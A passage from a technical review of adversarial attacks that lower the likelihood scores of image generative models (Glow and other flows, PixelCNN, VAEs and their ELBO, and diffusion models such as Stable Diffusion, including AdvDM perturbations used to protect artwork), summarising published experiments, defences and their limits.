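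Pope and colleagues also found that Glow's scores on CIFAR-10 varied noticeably between repeated evaluations at budgets of 8 and above, but negligibly below 8. They identified two sources of randomness in the code: the random initialization of the 1×1 convolutions and the noise that Glow adds to every image before scoring it. Pixel values are whole numbers and a flow needs continuous ones, so the program adds a random fraction of a level to each value, a step called dequantization. If the layers greatly magnify the attacker's perturbation, they may magnify this noise too.

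Pope and colleagues ruled out overflow because the highest value they saw, 10¹⁶, is far below the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. That value cannot come from the evaluation that produced the two-million figure, because even if it were the total for one image, it would have raised the average over 10,000 images to at least 300 million bits per dimension. The two-million figure is best read as "extremely high" rather than as a measurement accurate to two digits. The scores at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 do not have this problem.

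### When a flow stops being invertible

The change-of-variables formula is valid only if the flow is invertible, so that every image has its own latent code. Coupling layers are always invertible in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them non-invertible on a computer. Behrmann and colleagues give an example of a flow on two numbers in which every layer multiplies the second number by 0.1 and adds a constant. After eight layers, two inputs that were 1 apart have outputs 10⁻⁸ apart. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so rounding can merge the two outputs, and running the flow backwards then cannot recover the inputs. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse, because running the flow backwards magnifies a rounding error tenfold at every layer.

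Where this happens, the program still outputs a score, but it is no longer a probability density. A simple test is to encode an image, decode the result and compare it with the original. Behrmann and colleagues did this for a Glow and a Residual Flow, both pretrained on CIFAR-10. Glow reconstructed CIFAR-10 images and street numbers almost perfectly. On 10,000 images from each of several other datasets, its reconstructions contained infinite values for 25% of photographs of places, 37% of textures, 39% of small ImageNet images and 100% of pure noise images. The Residual Flow never failed in this way. Each of its layers adds to its input a function with a Lipschitz constant below 1, which bounds how much the layer and its inverse can stretch distances.

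Training protects a flow from such failures only near the training images, where the volume term discourages strong compression and the Gaussian term discourages strong stretching. An attacker can also search regions without training data, which neither term directly affects.

Behrmann and colleagues also found failures inside the training distribution. They trained flows on faces stored with only 32 levels per value, so dequantization spread each value over an interval eight ordinary levels wide. They then ran 200 PGD steps to maximize the reconstruction error within these intervals. The perturbed faces looked the same as the originals, yet the reconstructions broke down completely in two affine flows, including one whose scales were restricted to between 0.5 and 1 for stability. The Residual Flow's only reconstruction errors disappeared when its inverse was computed with more iterations.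 The comparison somewhat favours the Residual Flow, because memory limits forced the attack to use a rough approximation of its inverse.

Behrmann and colleagues restricted their perturbations to the dequantization interval around a training image, where all points are equally probable by construction. Any large drop in likelihood inside this interval would therefore have to be the model's error. Most attacks on likelihood can't establish such an error because nobody knows the true probability of the perturbed image. Behrmann and colleagues attacked the reconstruction rather than the likelihood, but the same restriction would make a decisive test of a flow's likelihoods. The attacks by Pope and colleagues don't provide this test, because a change of one full level leaves the interval.

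An exploding inverse does not by itself explain Glow's enormous scores. The inverse explodes where the flow compresses the image space on the way to the latent code, while the Gaussian term becomes huge where the flow stretches it. An affine flow can compress some directions and stretch others at the same time. Pope and colleagues looked for numerical causes of their unstable scores and found that a different way of computing determinants helped, but they did not report whether Glow could reconstruct the attacked images. Some of the highest scores may therefore not be densities.

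It is also unclear how much a Residual Flow's stability would protect its likelihood. The face model's 48 blocks could each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.98, so together they could in principle stretch a distance by a factor of 1.98⁴⁸, or about 10¹⁴. This bound is far too loose to rule out a very high score.

### Autoregressive models of images

An autoregressive model has no latent code. Its log-likelihood is the sum of each pixel's log-probability given the earlier pixels, so changing a pixel can lower it in two ways. First, the new value may be improbable. In a patch of clear sky, PixelCNN might assign a probability of 90% to the correct value and 0.1% to a value two levels higher. Raising the pixel by two levels then lowers its log-probability by log₂ 900, or nearly 10 bits. Second, the model predicts the pixels to the right and below from the altered one. If it assigns high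 probability to values that match the new one, their unchanged values become improbable too. An alternating pattern exploits both effects at nearly every pixel.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) measured the likelihoods that PixelCNN assigns to images made to fool a classifier. They perturbed CIFAR-10 test images by up to eight intensity levels, using random noise and four standard attacks on a separate classification network. The likelihood fell systematically under all of these perturbations, although PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension (higher means less likely), compared with 9,874 after random noise was added. Much of this rise is correct, because noise spread over the 17 integers from −8 to 8 adds about 4.1 bits of unpredictable information per value.

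A system that trusts only probable images would therefore fail under random noise. Song and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a random label to any image that scores 4.5 or more. They calculate that it would be right on about 91% of clean images and 11% of noisy ones, although the ordinary classifier inside it still gets 87% of the noisy images right.

None of these perturbations was chosen to lower PixelCNN's likelihood, so the measured drops are little evidence of how far an attack could lower it. Fooling a classifier also doesn't always require lowering the likelihood. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) used versions of Glow that both classify images and assign them likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, one version's likelihood was enough to detect every successful example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows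 the classifier's gradient. But 67% of attempts with the boundary attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the same version and kept a normal likelihood. The low likelihoods that Song and colleagues saw may therefore be a by-product of how their attacks searched for perturbations.

Backpropagation gives a direct attack on PixelCNN only part of the gradient it needs. The model that Song and colleagues used outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 levels a pixel can take, and the pixel's own value selects one of them. That selection has no useful gradient, so backpropagation can show how a pixel affects later predictions but not how changing it would affect its own term in the likelihood. The likelihood surface is also rugged. Song and colleagues took ten images that had been through FGSM and used L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser, to look for more probable images nearby, starting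 from 100 random points per image. Most attempts ended with a lower probability than before.

PixelDefend cleans images before classification with a procedure that needs no gradient. It goes through the pixel values in the order the model predicts them and sets each to the most probable level within 16 of the original. It processes 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. An out-of-distribution attacker could run the same loop and pick the least probable level each time. This would not find the worst perturbation, because the loop ignores how each choice affects later predictions, but it would try to lower every term of the log-likelihood in turn.

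The difficulty of following the gradient is no evidence of robustness. Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together, but the gradients vanished, and they concluded that such attacks were hard to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then broke the defence, cutting the classifier's accuracy to 9% by changing pixel values by about eight levels. Besides, the optimiser had failed to raise the likelihood, and the result with random noise shows that lowering it is much easier.

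Autoregressive scores may still be less prone to extreme values than Glow's. A pixel's NLL grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the network's outputs for the most likely level and for the pixel's actual level, whereas the Gaussian term of a flow grows with the square of the latent value.

### Why text needs a different attack

Pixel levels are whole numbers, but unlike tokens they have an order, and level 201 looks almost the same as level 200. A language model represents each token as a vector, and an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step along the gradient usually produces a vector that corresponds to no token.

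The attacker therefore has to search among replacements of whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of 100 tokens has about five million versions that differ in a single token, and each further change multiplies that number. The attacker can use gradients to choose which replacements to try first, but has to run the model on each candidate to learn its actual score.

The perturbation budget also has to be redefined for text. It can limit how many tokens an attacker replaces or require that the meaning be preserved, but neither rule guarantees that a reader won't notice the change. A single misspelling can considerably lower a sentence's likelihood, and this drop is correct because the misspelling is rare. Results for text therefore can't be compared directly with results for images, where the budget is a number of pixel levels.

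### Newer flows

Many recent flows replace the chain of layers with continuous movement. A network specifies a velocity at every point and time, and a data point follows these velocities to its latent code. Flow matching trains such a network to reproduce the velocities that carry noise to data. *FlowGuard* (2026) gives the resulting likelihood as

log p₁(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂z) dt

where f is the velocity and z₀ the latent code. The trace measures how fast the movement expands or compresses space at each moment, and the integral takes the place of the log-determinant.

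An attacker can also differentiate this score, although the gradient has to pass through every step of the numerical solver. If the velocity field has Lipschitz constant L, the full transformation can stretch distances by a factor of up to e^L, according to bounds collected by Behrmann and colleagues. L = 10 would allow a factor of about 22,000. Flow matching also fits velocities without maximising the likelihood, so its training lacks the two terms that, at least near the data, restrain stretching and compression in an ordinary flow.

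It is an open question how these models behave when an attack directly targets their likelihood, and published tests from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *FlowPure* (2025) uses continuous flows to remove adversarial perturbations from images, but the attacks in its experiments target classifiers. *FlowGuard* uses likelihood to protect intrusion detectors in energy systems from people who try to copy them by sending synthetic queries. It flags any query whose likelihood is below the range for legitimate ones. An out-of-distribution attack would try to push legitimate queries below that range, causing false alarms.

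## Attacks on variational autoencoders

An out-of-distribution attack on a VAE lowers the ELBO, which is used in place of the exact likelihood. The attack can do this by making the encoder output a poor approximate posterior, even if the model's likelihood for the input hardly changes.

### Attacking the ELBO step by step

A PGD attack on the ELBO repeats five steps:

1. The encoder takes the current image and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every value of the latent code.
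2. The program draws a number ηⱼ from a standard normal distribution for each latent value and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼηⱼ.
3. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction, and the program computes the ELBO from the squared error and the KL term.
4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the ELBO with respect to every pixel value.
5. The attacker takes a step that lowers the ELBO and projects the image back into the budget.

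Step 2 is the reparameterization trick, which VAE training also uses. A random draw of z has no derivative with respect to μ and σ. If the program draws η separately, it can compute z from μ, σ and η by multiplication and addition, and the gradient can pass through z.

Attacks on the latent code are faster than attacks that run the decoder at every step, because they need only the encoder. For 1,000 attacks on handwritten digits, Kos and colleagues needed 236 seconds with the encoder alone and 734 seconds with the decoder.

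The image enters the ELBO twice, once as the encoder's input and once in the comparison with the reconstruction. The attack can make the encoder produce a code that decodes to a different picture, which increases the squared error. It can also push the code away from the prior, which increases the KL divergence. Moving one latent mean from 0 to 5 adds 12.5 nats to this term, while shrinking one standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds only 1.8.

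The ELBO's reconstruction term compares the decoder's output with the perturbed input, so an attack can lower the ELBO even if the code and the reconstruction stay the same. A decoder usually can't reproduce a fine, noise-like pattern, so the pattern counts as error. If a 784-pixel digit was reconstructed perfectly and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 without changing the code or the reconstruction, the squared error rises from 0 to 7.84. The ELBO then falls by 3.92/σ₀² nats, where σ₀² is the decoder's fixed variance.

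### The inference gap

The ELBO differs from the log-likelihood by an amount that depends on the encoder. Let p(z | x) be the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the decoder and the prior together imply for an image. For any code z, Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x). Taking logarithms and averaging over codes from the encoder's distribution q gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

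The first two terms on the right are the ELBO, so

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The subtracted term is the inference gap. It is zero if the encoder outputs the true posterior and grows as the two distributions move apart. The log-likelihood depends only on the decoder and the prior. An attack that lowers the ELBO by 80 nats may have lowered the log-likelihood by 80 nats, widened the gap by 80 nats, or done some of both.

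A VAE with one latent variable and one pixel shows how large the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can become. The prior is a standard normal, and the decoder outputs a normal distribution with mean z and variance 0.1. For a pixel value of 1.1, the true posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/11. If a tiny change in the pixel makes the encoder output a mean of 5, with the variance still correct, the ELBO falls by 88 nats, 76 from the worse reconstruction and 12 from the greater distance to the prior. The log-likelihood stays practically the same, because the pixel has hardly changed and the log-likelihood does not depend on the encoder.

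A system that relies on the ELBO fails whether the attack opens an inference gap or lowers the likelihood itself. A better search for latent codes can fix only the inference gap.

To separate the two, an experimenter needs a tighter estimate of the attacked image's likelihood. The importance-weighted estimate draws K codes from the encoder's distribution and computes

log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x | zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x) ]

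With K = 1, the average of the importance-weighted estimate is the ELBO, and as K grows the estimate approaches log p(x). But it can fail on the images an attacker produces. In the one-pixel example, the true posterior is centred 13 standard deviations from the encoder's mean, so no practical number of draws from the encoder would land near it. The estimate would remain far too low, and the likelihood would appear to have collapsed.

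The codes therefore have to come from somewhere else. A Markov chain can sample them from the true posterior. An experimenter who has both the clean and attacked images can instead score the attacked image with the clean image's codes, which takes less computation. This works because the ELBO is a lower bound for any distribution over codes.

Condessa and Kolter report only the ELBO of their attacked images. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, computed importance-weighted estimates with 1,000 codes per image, but only for ordinary test images. Neither paper therefore measures how much of the damage is a real fall in likelihood.

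### Ten attacked digits

Condessa and Kolter's test of an ordinary VAE is the most direct measurement of an attack on the ELBO. They trained the model on MNIST with a 50-dimensional latent code and attacked ten test digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. The attack lowered the average ELBO from −28.28 to −113.97. Before the attack, the ten digits' average was close to the whole test set's average of −28.36, but ten images are a small sample.

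The drop is 85.7 nats, which would divide the density by about 10³⁷ if the ELBO equaled the log-likelihood. Averaged over 784 pixels, the drop is only 0.16 bits per dimension. Glow's score on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.9 bits per dimension, even though each value could move by only one level out of 255, a budget 25 times smaller than the one for the digits.

This comparison does not show that VAEs are more robust than flows. The two experiments used different images and budgets, and the size of the VAE's drop depends on σ₀², which Condessa and Kolter don't report. If the reconstructions stayed the same, halving σ₀² would double the part of the drop that comes from squared error.

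The decoder also limits how far the score can fall. Its outputs and the pixel values both lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error of one pixel cannot exceed 1. With σ₀² = ½, the reconstruction term can lose at most 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per pixel. The same limit applies to the log-likelihood. Scores in the millions, such as Glow's, could come only from the KL term, which has no upper limit.

Scoring the attacked digits with the codes of the clean ones limits how much of the 85.7 nats can be a real loss of likelihood. With σ₀² = ½, the reconstruction term is the negative squared error plus a constant. The constant would be about −449, so the reported scores must omit it. The clean squared error is then at most 28.3, or a Euclidean distance of 5.3 between a digit and its reconstruction. The perturbation can add at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 to this distance, so the squared error is at most about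 66. Up to the omitted constant, the average log-likelihood of the attacked digits is therefore at least −66. Their average ELBO is −114, so the inference gap would have to be at least 48 nats.

The result depends on the variance. For σ₀² = 1, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 61 nats. For σ₀² = 0.1, it allows the likelihood to fall by more than the observed drop, so it gives no useful lower bound on the gap. The gap could plausibly account for much of the damage, but confirming this would require knowing the variance or making a new measurement.

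Condessa and Kolter also report no test with random noise. Kos and colleagues ran one on digits, with noise about as large as this budget allows, and the reconstructions barely changed. If the same holds here, the VAE would lose about 8 nats from random changes of ±0.1 at σ₀² = ½, and most of the 85.7-nat loss would come from the attacker's choice of direction. The VAE that Condessa and Kolter trained to be provably robust lost much less under the same attack.

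### Attacks on reconstructions and latent codes

Most attacks on VAEs, including the early ones by Kos and colleagues, have aims other than lowering an input's likelihood. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make the decoder output a chosen target image. One version of their attack minimised the distance between the reconstruction and the target, and another minimised the KL divergence between the latent distributions of the perturbed input and the target. Both penalised the size of the perturbation. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, used a maximum damage attack, an untargeted attack that moves the reconstruction as far as possible from the original one.

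These attacks also lower the ELBO if the new reconstruction differs enough from the input. The ELBO compares the reconstruction with the perturbed image, which still looks like the original. If a picture of a 7 is reconstructed as a 0, the squared error is large and the ELBO falls. The KL term may stay normal, because the target's code is also ordinary. A detector that used only the KL term could therefore miss an attack that the full ELBO would detect.

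The score may fall only slightly if the target resembles the input pixel by pixel. For example, changing one small character in a scanned contract could alter its meaning while adding little squared error. Conversely, an attack on the ELBO can push the latent code far from the prior without producing a recognisable picture.

Camuto and colleagues also examined which of the encoder's outputs causes the damage. They attacked 25 images for each of several VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used the perturbed input to compute the encoder's mean, its standard deviation or both. Nearly all the change in the reconstruction came through the mean. The perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 10, which is easily visible on an MNIST digit, since a perturbation of that length spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each one by 0.36.

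In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked NVAE, a large VAE with many levels of latent codes, trained on photographs of faces. They combined 15 photographs with three target faces and looked for perturbations that moved the top-level codes towards the target's. The perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but the reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and direction of gaze or head. Kuzina and colleagues also measured a likelihood-based score after the attack.

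They then scored the images with a variant of the negative ELBO designed for anomaly detection, which replaces the encoder's output at the lowest k levels with the prior. The attacked faces scored worse than both the originals and the targets at every k. An attack meant to change a reconstruction can therefore also make the input look abnormal. They did not design the attack to worsen this score, so the result does not show how much worse a direct attack could make it.

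### Repairing the code with Monte Carlo sampling

In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues tried to undo such attacks by replacing the encoder's code. They hypothesized that an attacked image receives a code with low probability under the true posterior. If so, a Markov chain could start at that code and move to a better one without any change to the VAE.

They supported this with a result about very small perturbations. As the perturbation shrinks, the KL divergence between the true posteriors of the clean and attacked images shrinks faster than the perturbation's length, because the part of the divergence proportional to the perturbation averages out to zero. The true posterior is therefore stable near each image even if the encoder's output changes sharply. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't determine whether a budget of 0.1 is small enough.

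To test the hypothesis, they compared the codes of clean and attacked images. The value of p(z | x) is unknown because it contains p(x), but p(x) cancels in the ratio between two codes for the same image:

log ratio = log p(x | z₁) + log p(z₁) − log p(x | z₂) − log p(z₂)

Here x is the clean image, z₁ its code and z₂ the code of the attacked image. A high ratio means the attack has moved the code to a place that is improbable for the clean image. Kuzina and colleagues calculated the ratios for 500 attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, before and after the repair. The ratios shifted down after the repair, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution (p = 0.029).

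That is modest support. In their main experiments, the team made ten attacks from each of 50 images. If they made the 500 attacks here the same way, the attacks are not independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence. The ratios also use the clean image's posterior, while the inference gap of an attacked image depends on the attacked image's own posterior. The experiment is therefore evidence about the gap only if the two posteriors are close.

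The repair uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based sampling method. It treats the code as a ball rolling on a surface whose height is −log p(x | z) − log p(z), where x is now the attacked image. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a short time, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior. The chain tends to stay where the surface is low, because codes are more probable there. The method needs the decoder but not the clean image.

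Kuzina and colleagues tested the repair against attacks that used 50 PGD steps to make the encoder's output differ as much as possible from its output for the clean image. They compared the reconstructions of clean and attacked images with a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical:

| Dataset | Budget | Without repair | After HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
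| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

The recovery on coloured digits is the best evidence that an attack can misdirect the encoder while leaving the true posterior largely unchanged. Given only the attacked image, the chain found codes that decode to nearly the original picture. The repair achieved little on clothing thumbnails, either because the perturbation had changed the true posterior or because the chain had not moved far enough. Image similarity is also only an indirect guide to the likelihood. Computing the ELBO of the attacked images with codes drawn near the end of each chain would have given a more direct measure.

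The repair worked less well for a classifier that reads the latent code. On MNIST, at an attack budget of 0.1, it raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 8% to 25% but lowered its accuracy on clean digits from 90% to 76%. On clean coloured digits, accuracy fell from 100% to 42%. The classifier was trained on the encoder's means, so codes from a random chain probably differed from its training data.

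HMC also adds computation time. On MNIST, 500 steps increased the time per image from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.05. For NVAE on faces, 1,000 steps increased the time from 0.4 seconds to 63.

An attacker who knows about the repair can include the chain in the attack. Kuzina and colleagues tried this, and small perturbations no longer changed the reconstruction much. At budgets of 0.6 and above, the attack began to change the digit itself, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. The true posterior should then move, because the image has changed. The attack's failure at small budgets is weaker evidence for the repair, since the chain takes a different random path each time, which makes the attacker's gradient noisy. As with PixelDefend, a stronger search might succeed.

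### β-VAEs and hierarchical models

Changing the VAE itself can also make its codes harder to move. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, argue that an almost noiseless encoder can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images, so a small change in the input can lead to a very different reconstruction. Noise in the code counters this because the decoder must give similar outputs for all the codes one image might produce.

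A β-VAE encourages such noise by multiplying the KL term by a factor β above 1 during training. Camuto and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help. They derive a distance within which a perturbed image's reconstruction will more likely than not stay close to the original. For small perturbations, their lower bound on this distance grows with the encoder's smallest standard deviation and shrinks as the encoder's mean becomes more sensitive to the input.

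β-VAEs do not consistently improve robustness. In the 2022 experiments by Kuzina and colleagues, the most robust β-VAE raised the similarity of attacked reconstructions on MNIST from 0.70 to 0.75 at a budget of 0.1, but lowered it on Fashion-MNIST from 0.59 to 0.52. Larger values of β also make the model worse on clean images. With β = 10, the importance-weighted NLL of clean digits was 126.8 nats, compared with 88.3 for the ordinary VAE. Because clean digits already score 38.5 nats worse, a smaller drop under attack would not necessarily mean a better score after it.

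Willetts and colleagues preferred β-TCVAE, a method that penalises only the dependence between the values of the code. On three sets of synthetic images, the penalty made it harder for an attacker to match a target's code, though the benefit often declined at the highest settings. Kuzina and colleagues tested the method on other datasets and found no consistent improvement over the ordinary VAE.

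Hierarchical VAEs have several levels of codes, so an attacker has more to control. Willetts and colleagues first added the β-TCVAE penalty to hierarchical models in which the image depends directly on the lowest level only. The penalty did not improve robustness the way it had in single-level models, and they suggest this is because an attacker needs to manipulate only that lowest level. They then let the decoder use all the levels and applied the penalty at the top level. In one example, an attack on a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman made an ordinary VAE reconstruct someone who looked like the editor Anna Wintour, while the hierarchical model's output still looked like Jackman.

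How robust a model appears can depend on the attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested DRAW, a VAE that builds up an image over several steps, and rated resistance on a scale where 100 means that the attack made no progress towards its target. Against attacks on the latent code, the best version of DRAW scored 95 and a simple VAE scored 25. Against attacks on the output, DRAW scored 47 and the simple VAE scored 27. Most of DRAW's apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of attack. Neither score measures resistance to a direct attack on the ELBO, which would need a separate test.

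## Attacks on diffusion models and their use to protect artwork

In Stable Diffusion and similar image generators, a diffusion model learns the distribution of a VAE's latent codes and generates new ones, which the VAE's decoder turns into pictures. These latent diffusion models can imitate an artist's style from a handful of examples. Since 2023, artists have tried to prevent this by adding small perturbations to the pictures they publish. AdvDM, one of the first methods for computing these perturbations, is a version of the out-of-distribution attack.

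### The cost of an exact likelihood

A diffusion model generates an image x₀ through a chain of noisy versions x_T, …, x₁. The probability of the image is an integral over all possible chains, ∫ p(x₀, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T, which cannot be computed directly.

The integral can be avoided because the random generation process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow equation, which gives the same distribution at every noise level and can be treated as a continuous flow. The log-likelihood then follows from the same kind of formula as for flow matching, with an integral over the divergence of the velocity (the trace term) (*Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models*, 2025). *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* (2023) describes this likelihood as exact, although in practice the network only approximates the true velocity and the solver adds further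 errors.

The divergence is a sum of one derivative per input value. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 values, so an exact sum takes that many backward passes at every step of the solver. Researchers can estimate the sum from a few random directions, which takes much less computation but is noisy. An attacker would also need the gradient of the result, recomputed at every PGD step.

### How AdvDM works

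Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, avoid this calculation. They define an adversarial example for a diffusion model in the same way as Condessa and Kolter define an out-of-distribution attack, as the permitted perturbation that makes the picture least probable. To find it approximately, AdvDM raises the model's training loss, which is the error the network makes when it predicts the noise in a noisy code. Each round has five steps:

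1. The encoder turns the current picture into a latent code z.
2. The program draws a random noise vector η and a random noise level t, and mixes them with the code: z_t = √ᾱ_t z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) η. The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.
3. The denoising network predicts η from z_t, and the program computes the error.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the error through the denoiser and the encoder to the pixels.
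5. The program takes a PGD step of 1/255 that raises the error, within a budget of 8/255.

Liang and colleagues ran 40 rounds with fresh noise in each, which took about six seconds per picture. More rounds did more damage, but 1,000 rounds took nearly three minutes. Each round samples a single noise level, so 40 rounds cover at most 40 of the 1,000 levels that a diffusion process typically has.

### Does raising the loss lower the likelihood?

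Liang and colleagues start from the integral over chains and replace it with an average of p(x₀, …, x_T) over sampled chains. Such an average equals the integral only if each term is divided by the probability of drawing that chain. They leave out this divisor, so their average already differs from the likelihood.

They then replace minimising the average probability with maximising the average negative logarithm and present the two as equal, but they are different tasks. For example, a perturbation might change the probabilities of two equally likely chains from 0.4 each to 0.9 and 0.001. The average negative logarithm rises from 0.92 to 3.5, so the attack appears to have worked, but the average probability has also risen, from 0.40 to 0.45.

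Next, the derivation divides p(x₀, …, x_T) by q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀), the probability that the noising process produces the chain from the image. The stated justification is that q is a Gaussian whose parameters don't depend on the image. This is wrong as written, because the mean of x_t is √ᾱ_t x₀. The step is still harmless in the algorithm, because the chains are drawn from q. Each chain is then the image plus noise, so the mean cancels and the average of log q depends only on the noise variances.

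Although the derivation has invalid steps, its final expression is the negative ELBO when the chains come from q, and so is an upper bound on the NLL. AdvDM therefore attacks the ELBO, and, as with VAEs, raising this bound doesn't necessarily raise the NLL. The gap between the bound and the NLL measures how far the noising process differs from the model's own distribution over the chains that lead to the image. The attacker can't change the noising process, which is fixed, but can find images for which the model's distribution fits it badly.

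AdvDM's program also departs from the ELBO by leaving out the weight that the ELBO gives the error at each noise level. This makes no difference within a single round, because multiplying a gradient by a positive weight doesn't change its signs. But over 40 rounds, every sampled noise level moves the pixels equally far, even if it contributes little to the ELBO.

A larger problem is that the loss is related to the likelihood of the latent code z under the diffusion model, while the definition refers to the likelihood of the picture. Converting one into the other requires a decoder that outputs a probability distribution over pixels. The training of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder rewards perceptual similarity and realism as well as pixel accuracy (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*), so its decoder doesn't clearly define such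 a distribution. As in any VAE, a perturbation that misleads the encoder can also create an inference gap.

### Spoiled pictures and low likelihoods

The experiments test whether AdvDM stops a model from imitating pictures. In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues used textual inversion, which condenses a few pictures into a new "word" that a text-to-image model can use in prompts. They started with 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and aeroplanes, learned one word from every five photographs, and generated 50 images per word. They then scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as two sets of images become less alike, and with precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble the reference images.

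AdvDM had its greatest effect on sheep, where FID rose from 33 to 204 and precision fell from 0.64 to 0.006. For aeroplanes, FID rose from 39 to 170 and precision fell from 0.50 to 0.03. It had the least effect on cats, where FID rose from 35 to 127 and precision fell from 0.56 to 0.17. In a smaller test on aeroplanes, a perturbation budget of 2/255 left FID almost unchanged but cut precision from 0.66 to 0.30, and a budget of 4/255 doubled FID.

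For style transfer, the team had a model learn the styles of ten artists from 20 paintings each. For image-to-image synthesis, in which the model reworks a given picture, they used ordinary photographs. They judged the results of both tests by eye, and the protected pictures led to altered styles and unrealistic images. Perturbations computed on an open model also left chaotic textures in the output of a closed commercial service, but the effect was weaker.

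None of these numbers is a likelihood. The paper links them to likelihood by assuming that a condition c extracted from an image, such as a learned word, makes that image at least as probable as it is without c, so that p(x | c) ≥ p(x). Under this assumption, a low p(x | c) would prove a low p(x). But the experiments don't compute p(x | c). They generate new images from c and assess their quality, and a model can produce bad images from a condition without assigning the original image a low likelihood.

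Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, provide the best evidence that an attack can spoil a model's output without lowering the likelihood. They reversed AdvDM, using the perturbation to lower the training loss, which should help the model and, if anything, raise the likelihood of the code. The edited pictures still came out badly, this time blurred, and the perturbations were less conspicuous than AdvDM's. The blur is consistent with the finding by Karczewski and colleagues that diffusion models assign high likelihoods to blurred photographs. If perturbations in both directions ruin the output, we can't infer from ruined output whether the likelihood rose or fell.

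Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), two of whom had worked on AdvDM, later made the same distinction in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*. They point out that poor images need not have low log-likelihoods, so attacking the likelihood is an indirect way to spoil a model's output.

AdvDM has not been confirmed to lower the likelihood of the pictures it protects, and published likelihoods for protected pictures are hard to find. An experimenter could partly settle the question by using the probability-flow equation to compute the likelihoods of the latent codes of clean pictures, protected pictures, and pictures with random noise of the same size as the protective perturbation. This would take far less computation than an attack because it needs no gradient with respect to the picture.

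### The encoder as the weak point

AdvDM's gradient passes through both the denoiser and the encoder, so either could be responsible for the damage. In an experiment reported in their appendix, Liang and colleagues attacked the encoder alone, pushing the latent code as far as possible from its original position without using the diffusion model. On 100 aeroplane photographs, this attack raised FID from 55 to 175, compared with 186 for AdvDM, and reduced precision slightly more than AdvDM did.

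Xue and colleagues concluded that the encoder is the weak point. An attack could change the latent code ten times as much as the pixels, with both on a normalised scale. Edits of protected pictures also had much the same distortions as protected pictures that had only been encoded and decoded. When the team bypassed the encoder and perturbed the latent code itself, with a budget nearly ten times the usual one for pixels, the denoiser's noise predictions remained reasonable. They also found that leaving out the gradient through the denoiser halved the computation without weakening the protection.

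*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also reports that PGD becomes much less effective when it cannot use the encoder's gradients. The perturbation alters intermediate values inside the denoiser, but the differences shrink before they reach the output.

Some diffusion models have no encoder and work on pixels directly, which allows a cleaner test. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the same kind of attack on both types and measured the FID of edited pictures:

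| Model | Works on | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent codes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latent codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
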